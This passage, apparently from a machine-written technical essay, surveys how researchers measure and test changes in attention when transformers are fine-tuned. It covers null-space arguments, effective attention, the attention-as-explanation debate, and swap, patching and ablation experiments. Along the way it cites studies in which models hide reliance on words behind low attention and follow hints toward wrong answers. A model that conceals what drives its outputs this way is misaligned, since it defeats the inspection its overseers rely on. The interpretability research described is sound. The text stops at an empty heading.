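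Upstream changes also make it harder to tell what a head is reading, as with the word "a" in the Zambia passage. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each input word contributes to BERT's vector at each position. The word at that position usually contributed more than any other single word, but its contribution fell in deeper layers.

### Different weights, same output

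A change in attention can also leave a head's output unchanged. Suppose a head at the fourth token can attend to all four tokens so far, and its OV part maps them to the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Head output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Backbone | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fine-tuned | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

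Sink mass falls from 0.4 to 0.1, previous-token attention rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the JS divergence between the rows is 0.19 nats. The attention change is large, but it has no effect on later parts of the model because the head writes the same vector in both cases.

Brunner and colleagues proved that this is possible whenever a text is long enough. Let $u_j$ be what the head would write if it gave all its attention to token $j$, as before, and let $\delta_j$ be the change in that token's weight. The output stays the same if

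$$\sum_j \delta_j u_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0 ,$$

where the second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1. A head's vectors $u_j$ can vary in at most $d_v$ independent directions, where $d_v$ is the number of entries in a value vector. The first condition therefore amounts to at most $d_v$ equations, and the second adds one more. With $n$ visible tokens there are $n$ unknowns, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can move without any effect. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive too.

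In the example, $n$ is 4 and $d_v$ is 2, so the attention weights can move in one direction without changing the head's output, and fine-tuning moved them in that direction. A head in Llama-3-8B has 128 entries in each value vector, so at the 1,000th token of a text, its weights can move in at least 871 directions without changing the output. The argument doesn't apply at early positions, where the head can attend to too few tokens.

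The changes that satisfy the first condition form the left null space of the head's value vectors. A head can't produce every set of weights, because it has to compute them from queries and keys, so the existence of this space doesn't mean that most changes in attention are harmless. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative set of weights only if the head's own computation could produce it. This limit matters less when comparing two trained models, because real heads produced both patterns.

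A better reason for doubt is that the training loss does not directly push attention along the null space. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, the gradient with respect to token $j$'s weight is $u_j \cdot g$. Along any null-space direction $\delta$, the slope of the loss is $\sum_j \delta_j (u_j \cdot g)$, which is zero. However, the head uses the same query and key weights for every row of every text, so an update that helps in one row can change attention in other rows without affecting the output there. Some of the difference between two fine-tuned patterns will therefore usually have no effect on the output, but it would take a coincidence for this to be true of the whole difference.

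The formula from the previous section provides a test by splitting the change in a head's output into a part from changed values and a part from changed attention, $\sum_j (A_{ij}^F - A_{ij}^B)\,u_j^B$. Null-space changes in attention contribute nothing to the second part. If the norm of that part is small compared with that of the head's usual output, the new attention pattern has little effect with the backbone's values, however large the JS divergence. Computing the same sum with the fine-tuned model's values is also useful, since fine-tuning may have made a token's value matter more.

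### Effective attention and vector norms

Brunner and colleagues also proposed effective attention, a corrected attention pattern that leaves out the part of each row that lies in the null space. Both rows in the example become (0, 0.17, 0.17, 0.33), so the apparent difference disappears.

These corrected weights sum to 0.67, and in other cases some can be negative, so entropy and JS divergence no longer apply. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, called efficient attention, that keeps each row a probability distribution.

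In BERT, ordinary attention weights peak on the separator token in the middle layers. Effective attention, the corrected version, removes this peak. The two are identical on texts shorter than 64 tokens because BERT's value vectors have 64 entries.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed weighting attention by vector length, which also gives the separator less weight. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of $u_j$ was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words.

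The two methods disagree about BERT's classification token. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributes little relative to the attention it receives. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, found that effective attention discounts the separator but not the classification token. One possible reason is that a short vector is not necessarily in the null space. If no combination of other tokens can reproduce its direction, effective attention leaves its weight unchanged even if the vector is a thousand times shorter than the rest, whereas multiplying by length would reduce it.

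We can apply both methods to a growing sink. In the earlier worked row, the weights went from (0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.80, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05). Suppose the first token's vector has length 0.1, while the other three have length 1 and point in independent directions. For effective attention, suppose instead that the first token's vector is exactly zero.

| Measure | First token | Other three tokens together |
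|---|---:|---:|
| Attention weight | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| Weight times vector length | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| Effective attention | 0 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.20 |

Both corrections show that the first token itself contributes almost nothing. But a change in sink mass still matters, because more attention on the sink leaves less weight for the other tokens.

If the attention weights on the other tokens keep their proportions, a change in sink mass from $s$ to $t$ multiplies those tokens' contribution by $(1-t)/(1-s)$. An increase from 0.10 to 0.20 reduces the contribution by 11%, and an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 halves it. But a head with a sink mass of 0.98 already wrote very little, so its output should also be compared with the length of the residual stream it adds to.

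Sun and Marasović also used effective attention to repeat a comparison by Kovaleva and colleagues, who had found that fine-tuning BERT changed attention most in the last two layers. They fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and found that effective attention also changed most in those layers. The late changes are therefore not confined to the null space. The comparison doesn't show whether the changes began in those layers or whether the tasks depended on them.

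### The argument over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's prediction, a closely related question. Most of the experiments used LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word and carry information in a hidden state. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier uses that average to make the prediction.

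In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was only 0.37, but it was about 0.65 with a simpler model that processed each word separately.

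They then changed only the attention weights of trained models. For one negative review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the JS divergence between these weights and the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69 nats.

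One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words can determine the answer. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, moving its attention usually changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. The film reviews averaged 179 words, which left 179 weights to adjust and only one predicted probability to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

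- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to attend equally to every word. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1), for example from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. On diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different seeds.** They trained the same model from several random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. It varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.
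- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own, to test whether the weights contain useful information about the words.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. It had to work on all texts at once.

The adversary succeeded, though less dramatically than the search on single texts. On film reviews, one version had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model, with an average JS divergence of 0.405 nats between their attention weights. But attention weights from an adversary made poor guides for the simpler model, as these F1 scores show:

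| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights did capture something about which words matter, but a different set could support the same predictions. I think both papers are right about this, and they disagree mostly about what should count as an explanation. The adversary is the most relevant result for comparing a backbone with its fine-tuned version, since both sets of weights come from working models. It shows that two models can differ greatly in attention and still make the same predictions.

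A fall in attention to a word can also mislead. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) showed that models, including BERT, can put almost no attention weight on certain words and still rely on them. So if a model fine-tuned to sort job applications attends less to words such as "she", that alone is no evidence that it has stopped using them.

These findings only partly carry over to large transformers. In these LSTMs, the classifier received all its input through one attention layer. A transformer may have a thousand heads, and the residual stream carries information around each of them. If scrambling one head's weights has little effect on the answer, other heads may be providing the same information, so the effect sizes in LSTMs are of little use for predicting the effect of a single head in Llama.

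Brunner and colleagues proved that attention weights in transformers can also change without changing the output. The vector at one position also contains information from other words, a problem that gets worse with every layer of attention. The test with different seeds applies directly to transformers too, and a comparison of fine-tuned models needs the same control anyway.

### Many attention patterns for one task

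There is also direct evidence from transformers, though very small ones. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets. After a string such as "( [ ]", the model must predict which kind of bracket closes next. A textbook solution keeps a list of open brackets and looks up the most recent, so one might expect the second layer to attend to the last unmatched bracket.

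Most of the trained models did not show this pattern, although all were at least 97% accurate. Wen and colleagues compared attention across 40 random starting points, using the sum of squared differences between two patterns. On one 16-bracket string, the average was 2.20 for models with position information, 2.27 for models without it, and 2.85 for pairs of random patterns.

A model whose second layer attended equally to all brackets also solved the task with over 99% accuracy. This works because a matched pair should have no effect on what comes next. The model can make the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel out, leaving only the unmatched brackets in the sum. Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, given suitable value vectors.

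Fine-tuned models should differ much less than this, because they start from the same weights instead of random ones. When Wen and colleagues held the first layer's output constant, the average difference fell to 0.24. The experiment therefore shows how much models can differ while still doing the task, but not how much fine-tuning would make them differ.

The models with different patterns did much worse on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. They also did worse the less completely their matched brackets cancelled out. Wen and colleagues calculated that cancellation from the attention scores and the values together. So two models that attend differently can perform equally well on the test texts but behave differently on untested inputs.

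### Where attention changed and where the task was done

Li, Sen and colleagues tested more directly whether changes in attention identify the parts of a fine-tuned model that matter. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation, and calculated two quantities for each layer.

The first was the KL divergence between the attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, averaged over heads. The second was the layer's importance for the task, which they estimated with a gradient-based approximation of activation patching. This approximation predicts how much worse the answer would be if a connection carried information from a damaged prompt. In a film review, for instance, the damaged prompt replaced "tedious" with a mask. They kept the 400 most important connections in each model and added up their scores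 by layer.

Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Li, Sen and colleagues call the relation weak but give no correlation coefficient.

The importance scores do identify connections that affect performance more than random ones. In an actual patching experiment, disrupting the top 400 connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The large drop from disrupting random connections also shows that the tasks depend on much more than the top 400.

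The attention side of the comparison is less secure, because of the KL values of roughly 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B. A weakening sink could produce numbers of this size on its own. If the first token's weight in a row fell from 0.9 to 0.0001, the sink's part of the KL divergence would be

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.0001} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9999} \approx 8.0 \text{ nats},$$

before counting any change among the other tokens. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm. If the values are in bits, 7 bits is 4.9 nats, and a fall from 0.9 to about 0.003 would be enough.

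Losing the sink almost completely would be surprising, because Gu and colleagues found nearly unchanged sink rates in the chat versions of three LLaMA models. Li, Sen and colleagues don't report sink mass, so their results can't show whether the sink nearly disappeared or the KL values reflect a measurement problem. If sinks did weaken, ranking the layers by KL may largely rank them by how much sink mass they lost, which could be unrelated to the task.

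The much lower KL values for Llama-2-7B are also weak evidence that larger models need less change. The two Llama models come from different generations. Their batch sizes also differed, as did the number of passes over the training data on most datasets.

Even with perfect measurements, there is reason to expect a mismatch between how much a layer's attention changes and how important the layer is. A layer's importance score includes its MLP, and MLPs were prominent among the top connections, so a layer could rank high without its heads contributing much. Comparing each head's change in attention with that same head's importance would be more informative.

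Li, Sen and colleagues also measured importance only in the fine-tuned model. This identifies the parts that perform the task, but not necessarily the parts that made the model better at it. For example, a head that already found the sentiment word in the backbone, and still does, would be important even though fine-tuning didn't change it. Finding the cause of an improvement requires swapping parts between the backbone and the fine-tuned model.

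Upstream effects would add to the mismatch. If fine-tuning improves an MLP in layer 5, that layer may become more important for the task, but the resulting changes in attention patterns all occur in layer 6 or later.

Attention in late layers may also have less influence on the answer. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed the information that attention brings in from other tokens, in a chosen layer of a GPT-style model and every layer after it. The later they started, the less the predictions generally changed. But a later start leaves fewer layers to suppress, so some decline in the effect was inevitable. Suppressing one layer at a time would be a better test of whether late attention matters less.

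The study is good evidence that the size of an attention change doesn't reliably show where the model performs a task. It doesn't show that the attention changes were irrelevant to the improvement, because nobody reversed them to check.

### Crediting an improvement to attention

Jeon and Strube (2025), in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, reach the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning improves performance by increasing the model's focus on entities. They fine-tuned five small models with LoRA to sort film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive, and measured attention in the last layer, averaged over heads. They treated every noun phrase of up to four words as an entity and divided this attention into the shares between entities, between entities and other tokens, and among the other tokens.

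Their text reports that attention between entities rose in all five models. Their own table of results shows that it fell in four of them:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in attention between entities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38% | 60% | −0.91 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 52% | −0.94 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 52% | −0.62 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 52% | −0.49 points |
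| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 61% | +0.04 points |

The text also reports that attention among the other tokens decreased, but in the table it increased in four models. Unless the signs in the table are wrong, the measurements contradict the explanation.

The three shares should cover all attention between different tokens, so their changes should add up to zero, but for Llama-3.2-1B they add up to +2.80 points. That is more than the change in attention between entities in any of the models. This could happen if the total included tokens that belong to none of the three shares, such as the start token. Part of the apparent shift would then come from a weaker attention sink, meaning that less attention goes to tokens like the start token.

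Jeon and Strube observed that accuracy and attention changed in the same training run, but they did not intervene on attention. Their limitations section describes attention as a correlate rather than a definitive cause. Their LoRA adapters also trained the value and output weights, which could have improved accuracy even if the new attention pattern contributed nothing. The task also did not test entity tracking, which is following what happens to people and things over the course of a text, and most of the reviews were single sentences.

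Phi-3.5-mini gained 19 percentage points in accuracy while none of its three attention shares moved by more than 0.16 points. This is evidence against a general shift of attention towards entities as the cause, but attention could still be involved. The shares are averaged over the heads of one layer, so a large change in a single head might not show up, and the head that mattered might be in an earlier layer. Putting the backbone's attention patterns back into the fine-tuned Phi, one head at a time, would show whether any of the 19 points depend on changes in attention.

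## Interventions that locate the cause of a change in behaviour

To show that a change in attention caused a change in behaviour, an experimenter has to reverse the attention change and see whether the old behaviour returns. The experiments below are ordered roughly by the resources they need, from least to most. They all require prompts on which the original and fine-tuned models differ, and a numerical measure of the behaviour, such as the share of prompts on which the model gives the new answer.

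### Swapping attention patterns

The most direct test is to run the fine-tuned model with the backbone's attention patterns:

1. Run the backbone on a prompt and save the attention pattern of every head under test.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same tokens, but replace the weights from the softmax in those heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the fine-tuned model compute everything else as usual, and record its answer.
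4. Repeat in the other direction, with the fine-tuned model's patterns in the backbone.

In step 2, each head outputs $h_i = W_O^F\sum_j A_{ij}^B\,v_j^F$. The values $v_j^F$ are computed during the current run, so in later layers they include the effects of swaps in earlier layers.

Suppose the backbone gives the new answer on 20% of prompts and the fine-tuned model gives it on 80%. If we replace the fine-tuned model's attention patterns with the backbone's, it still gives the new answer on 75%. If we do the reverse, the backbone gives it on 25%. In each direction, the patterns account for 5 of the 60 percentage points between the models, or about 8%. Most of the change in behaviour therefore has another cause, even if the patterns differ greatly.

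The two directions don't always agree. Write $Y(a,b)$ for the result with patterns from model $a$ and everything else from model $b$. Then

$$I = \bigl[Y(F,F)-Y(B,F)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(F,B)-Y(B,B)\bigr].$$

The left bracket is what the fine-tuned model loses when it gets the old patterns, and the right bracket is what the backbone gains from the new ones. The difference, $I$, is the interaction between the patterns and the rest of the model. In these invented cases, the backbone is always at 0.20 and the fine-tuned model at 0.80:

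| Case | Backbone with new patterns | Fine-tuned model with old patterns | Gain | Loss | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patterns matter little | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both changes are necessary | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Either change is enough | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.50 |

The new answer could require both the new attention patterns and the retrained values if the patterns put weight on an instruction that only those values can turn into the answer. If either change alone is enough, restoring the old patterns has little effect, and researchers who swapped patterns only in that direction would wrongly conclude that attention was unimportant.

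An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. Suppose the new answer's score starts 4 below the old answer's, and the new patterns and the other changes each narrow the gap by 2. The probability of the new answer is 0.02 with neither change, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. Adding the patterns alone therefore raises the probability by 0.10, while adding them after the other changes raises it by 0.38, even though they narrow the gap by 2 in both cases. Researchers can check for this effect by computing the interaction on the scores as well as the probabilities.

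A bigger risk is that the swap combines patterns and values that never occur together in either model, so a changed answer may only be a sign of damage. A few checks help:

- Putting a model's own saved patterns back into it should leave its scores unchanged.
- Both models should keep their answers on prompts where they already agree.
- Swapping the same number of random heads or layers should have much less effect.
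- The answers should move towards those of the model that supplied the patterns, and not just get worse.

A full swap of attention weights changes both how much attention goes to the first token, the sink, and how a head divides the rest among the other tokens. To test only the division, an experimenter can keep the fine-tuned model's sink mass $s_i^F$ and give every other token the weight $(1-s_i^F)\,r_j^B$, where $r_j^B$ are the backbone's weights renormalised over those tokens.

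### A swap between two stages of training

Gupta and colleagues ran this experiment in both directions on Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They compared versions of each model from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". On one set of questions, the hint raised the probability of the wrong option by about 7.5 percentage points more after the final stage than before it.

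Swapping the attention patterns of all heads in six middle layers moved each version's response to the hint 72% to 73% of the way to the other's in Tulu, and 61% to 62% in OLMo. Putting a version's own patterns back reproduced its scores to four decimal places on a check prompt, and answers to questions without hints stayed correct.

The random-layer control failed at first in Tulu. Two random sets of layers moved the response 63% to 74% of the way, about as far as the middle layers did. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which has a head that strongly influences the answer. Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets per model without that layer, and none moved the response even 30% of the way. They noticed layer 17's role on the same questions, fewer than 60 per model, so the exact location needs to be confirmed on new ones. The evidence that much of the difference passes through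 attention is stronger, because the swap worked in both directions and in both models.

The same study shows that an attention statistic can point to the wrong heads. In each model, Gupta and colleagues had identified three heads that often attend most to the letter of the hinted option, and do so more often after the final training stage. Swapping patterns only in the layers with these heads moved behaviour 27% to 29% in the wrong direction in Tulu, and about halfway in the right direction in OLMo. One possible reason is that a head can attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it.

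Swapping queries, keys and values separately showed that the queries had the largest effect in both models. In Tulu, swapping the queries moved the response 50% of the way in one direction, swapping the keys moved it 45%, and swapping the values moved it 38%. These percentages add up to 133% because each measures the effect of one swap alone, not a share of a whole.

### Swapping weights

A pattern swap shows whether an effect passes through attention, but not whether it began there or in an earlier MLP. Swapping weights can show where it began. The experimenter copies one kind of weight, such as the QK weights of every layer, from the fine-tuned model into the backbone, and then from the backbone into the fine-tuned model. With LoRA, the experimenter only needs to switch off the adapters on the chosen matrices.

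The table shows which swaps should change the behaviour if fine-tuning acted by a single route:

| What fine-tuning did | Patterns | QK weights | OV weights | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained a head's QK weights, which redirected it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Retrained an MLP, which redirected a later head | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Retrained what a head passes on, without redirecting later heads | No | No | Yes | No |
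| Retrained the last MLP | No | No | No | Yes |

An intervention should copy query and key weights together. If training doubled $W_Q$ and halved $W_K$, every attention score would stay the same, but copying only $W_Q$ into the backbone would double the scores there. In models whose heads share keys and values, replacing one head's key weights also changes the other heads in its group. Interactions are a problem here too, because copied weights receive inputs from layers they were not trained with.

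Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of six heads from a backbone into its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned Tulu model chose the hinted wrong option on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81% to 82% after it. Copying the shared key and value weights had no larger effect.

A positive control copied only the MLPs of the first two layers from the fine-tuned model into the backbone, which raised the backbone's rate of choosing the hinted option from 21% to 57%. Copying weights can therefore change behaviour in this set-up, so the lack of an effect from the six heads is informative. The control is weaker evidence about what makes a model follow hints, because the copied MLPs may mainly have helped the backbone to answer in chat format at all. They raised its accuracy in that format without a hint from 3% to 22%.

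Researchers can also swap whole layers between models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, gradually replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B with those of its chat version. The model began to follow instructions once half the layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained it, it at first named OpenAI, and correctly named Google only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a few prompts, but it shows how swapping whole layers can narrow the search for the cause of a change before finer swaps.

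### Patching what a head writes

Cross-model activation patching replaces a component's output in one model with the same component's output in the other, on the same prompt. For an attention head, this transfers the attention pattern and the content together. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* shows how patching the pattern differs from patching the content, although it patches between two prompts in a single model.

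*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses prompts that contain records such as A→B, and the model has to look up the right one. Suppose prompt 1 asks about C and contains C→D, while prompt 2 asks about A and contains A→B and C→E. Putting prompt 1's attention pattern into the run on prompt 2 should make the head read C→E, so the model answers E. Putting in prompt 1's head output instead should carry over D. In the two models tested, patching the pattern produced E in 78% and 71% of cases, and patching the output produced D in 81% and 94%.

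*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to patch between a backbone and its fine-tuned versions. It tested entity tracking by giving Llama-7B texts about seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". It compared Llama-7B with Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, and with Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on arithmetic. Arithmetic training improved accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%.

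In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads that does the task in four steps:

1. At the first mention of the box's label, some heads collect information about the sentence it is in.
2. At the label in the question, other heads work out the position of the right object.
3. At the last token, "transmitter" heads pick up that position.
4. "Fetcher" heads, also at the last token, use the position to attend to the object and copy its name to the output.

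They then tested the same 72 heads in each model, with every other head held at its average output:

| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B (full fine-tuning) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0% to 1%, so the original heads clearly still account for much of the accuracy. But the 89% figure overstates how much of the improvement they explain, because Llama-7B already had most of that accuracy. The original 72 heads alone reproduce only 7 points of Goat's 16-point gain. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all the original ones. The added heads performed the same kinds of functions as the original heads.

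To find which step had improved, outputs from the arithmetic models were patched into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Patching the fetcher heads brought Llama-7B up to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and patching the transmitter heads also raised its accuracy a lot.

The fetcher result is weak evidence about where the improvement arises, because these heads come at the end of the circuit and write the answer, so their output includes the benefit of every earlier improvement. The transmitter result is more informative about attention. In the circuit as described, transmitter heads affect the fetchers' queries, so patching them should help by changing where the fetchers attend. At least part of the gain therefore probably comes from this change in attention, and swapping only the fetchers' attention patterns would measure how much.

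Researchers can also patch only a fine-tuned head's values into the backbone. If this improves the backbone more than patching in the head's full output, the backbone's own attention pattern may suit those values better than the fine-tuned pattern does.

### Disabling the heads that changed

Disabling a head needs only one model at a time. The usual method replaces the head's output with its average over many texts, because setting the output to zero can put the model into a more unusual state. The experimenter should select the heads with the largest attention changes on one set of prompts and disable them on another, because some of the changes on the first set may be due to chance.

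The control is to disable random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set and drawn from the same layers, because some layers matter more than others for almost any task. With ten random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which occurs when disabling the selected heads has a bigger effect than disabling any of the random sets. Reaching 0.01 requires 99 random sets.

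Disabling heads in the fine-tuned model shows whether the model relies on them. To find out whether fine-tuning made them important, the experimenter also has to disable the same heads in the backbone and compare the effects.

### Believing the prompt or believing memory

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for conflicts between a prompt and a model's own knowledge. One of their prompts stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then asked the model to complete a sentence about his sport. "Basketball" counted as relying on the context, and "football" or "soccer" as relying on memory. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 764 to 870 prompts. Both versions received identical tokens, without a chat template.

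They gave each head a score for how strongly a small change in its output would move the model between the two answers. "Context heads" favour the answer in the prompt and "memory heads" the one the model learned in training. The overlap figures in the table are the number of top-ranked heads or connections that the two versions share, divided by the number of distinct ones. The connections come from a separate analysis. Arrows run from the base version to the tuned one:

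| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reliance on a short false sentence | 0.675 → 0.263 | 0.645 → 0.220 | 0.870 → 0.369 |
| Reliance on a longer false passage | 0.983 → 0.954 | 1.000 → 0.878 | 0.997 → 0.992 |
| Overlap of heads | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Overlap of connections | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Fall in reliance after disabling five context heads, base | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
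| Same, instruction-tuned | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Instruction tuning reduced reliance on short false sentences by 0.41 to 0.50, even though its purpose is to make models follow the user. This reduction almost disappeared when several sentences of supporting detail accompanied the same falsehood, so tuning made the models rely less on bare assertions but not on false context in general.

Pandere and colleagues then strengthened or disabled the top five context heads and the top five memory heads. They used three interventions on each group in six models, and reliance on the context moved in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. Disabling ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of the network changed this reliance by 0.03 or less on average. The context heads had a larger effect than every random set in all six models, and the memory heads did in all but the two Llama versions.

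Setting a head to its average and setting it to zero are nearly the same test, so the 36 successes are not fully independent. The random-head control is better evidence. The tuned models relied on the context less before any heads were disabled, so their smaller absolute falls don't show that the heads lost their role. As a share of the starting level, disabling the context heads removed 95% of the reliance in base Gemma and 92% in tuned Gemma, compared with 64% and 55% in Qwen and 46% and 38% in Llama.

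Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "gates" the circuit, meaning it keeps the same heads but changes how strongly they act. They have good evidence that the same heads remain important, although Qwen's overlap of 0.60 only just reaches the threshold they set in advance for high overlap. Their evidence on what caused the drop in reliance is much weaker. The overlap was just as high for the longer passages, where behaviour hardly changed, so keeping the same heads can't explain why the short sentences lost their influence.

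Finding the cause of the change would have required swapping parts of the computation between the base and tuned models, which the paper lists as future work. After tuning, the context heads might attend less to the false word, pass on less information from it, or compete with a stronger signal from the model's memory. Swapping the attention patterns and, separately, the value vectors on these prompts could distinguish these three explanations.

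### When training adds heads or connections

Other studies also find that much of what later training adds depends on heads the model already had. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained one starting model in nine ways to rely on evidence in its prompt. The two methods that clearly worked used largely the same heads as the starting model. Before training, they had found a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with using such evidence. Subtracting it from the trained models suppressed the gains, but adding it to the starting model could reproduce only 35% of the larger of the two gains without unacceptable side effects.

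Wang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes connections much more than components, argue that such results depend on the choice of task. Unlike their study, earlier ones often used tasks that the model already did well before fine-tuning. GPT-2, for example, chooses the correct name about 98% of the time on one such task. There is little reason for training to build a new circuit when the existing one works.

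They also applied their finding by giving the LoRA adapters a higher rank in the layers whose connections had changed most. This improved average accuracy by 2.46% over ordinary LoRA with a similar number of trained parameters, which suggests that the changes in connections are not just noise from the method.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) makes the strongest claim that training brings new heads into a circuit. It maps circuits for mathematics problems before and after models learned to reason at length. After distillation (here, training on a stronger model's reasoning), about two thirds of the original model's circuit heads were still active, and many others had joined the circuit. Supervised fine-tuning also added heads, most of which stayed. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and many of those dropped out as training continued.

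To test whether the new heads matter, they set the outputs of five to ten of them to zero in two distilled models. They did the same with heads found only in the backbone's circuit. The table shows accuracy in percent on two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model and heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
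| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, new heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, backbone-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, new heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, backbone-only heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

These results don't support a clear special role for the new heads. In the smaller model, disabling them hurt performance on AIME more than disabling the backbone-only heads did, but hurt it less on the other two tests. In the larger model, disabling them raised scores on three of the four tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a fall from 30.0 to 26.6 means one fewer problem solved.

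Park and colleagues also disabled heads they had identified using trivia questions, and the smaller model then scored zero on every test. Even a score of zero therefore doesn't show that the disabled heads specialise in reasoning. The experiment had no control in which random heads from the same layers were disabled.

The circuit maps may also exaggerate how many heads are new. Park and colleagues mapped each model using text in its own style as the normal input and text in the other model's style as the corrupted input, so the two maps come from different comparisons. A small change in strength could also make a head count as new, by moving it from just below the cutoff in the backbone to just above it after fine-tuning.

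These studies probably disagree less than their titles suggest. The backbones could already do entity tracking and handle knowledge conflicts, or already had heads for them, while Wang and colleagues chose problems on which training had a lot to add. The studies also count different things, since a model can keep its most important heads while the connections between them change. Nobody has yet compared easy and hard tasks in the same model with the same method, which would be the best test of this explanation.

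Even when a circuit keeps most of its heads, measurements made before fine-tuning can become unreliable. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tracked circuits throughout supervised fine-tuning and found that they kept changing, so components located before training were a poor guide to what would matter later. An experimenter should therefore look for important heads in both the backbone and the fine-tuned model.

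### From an attention statistic to a cause

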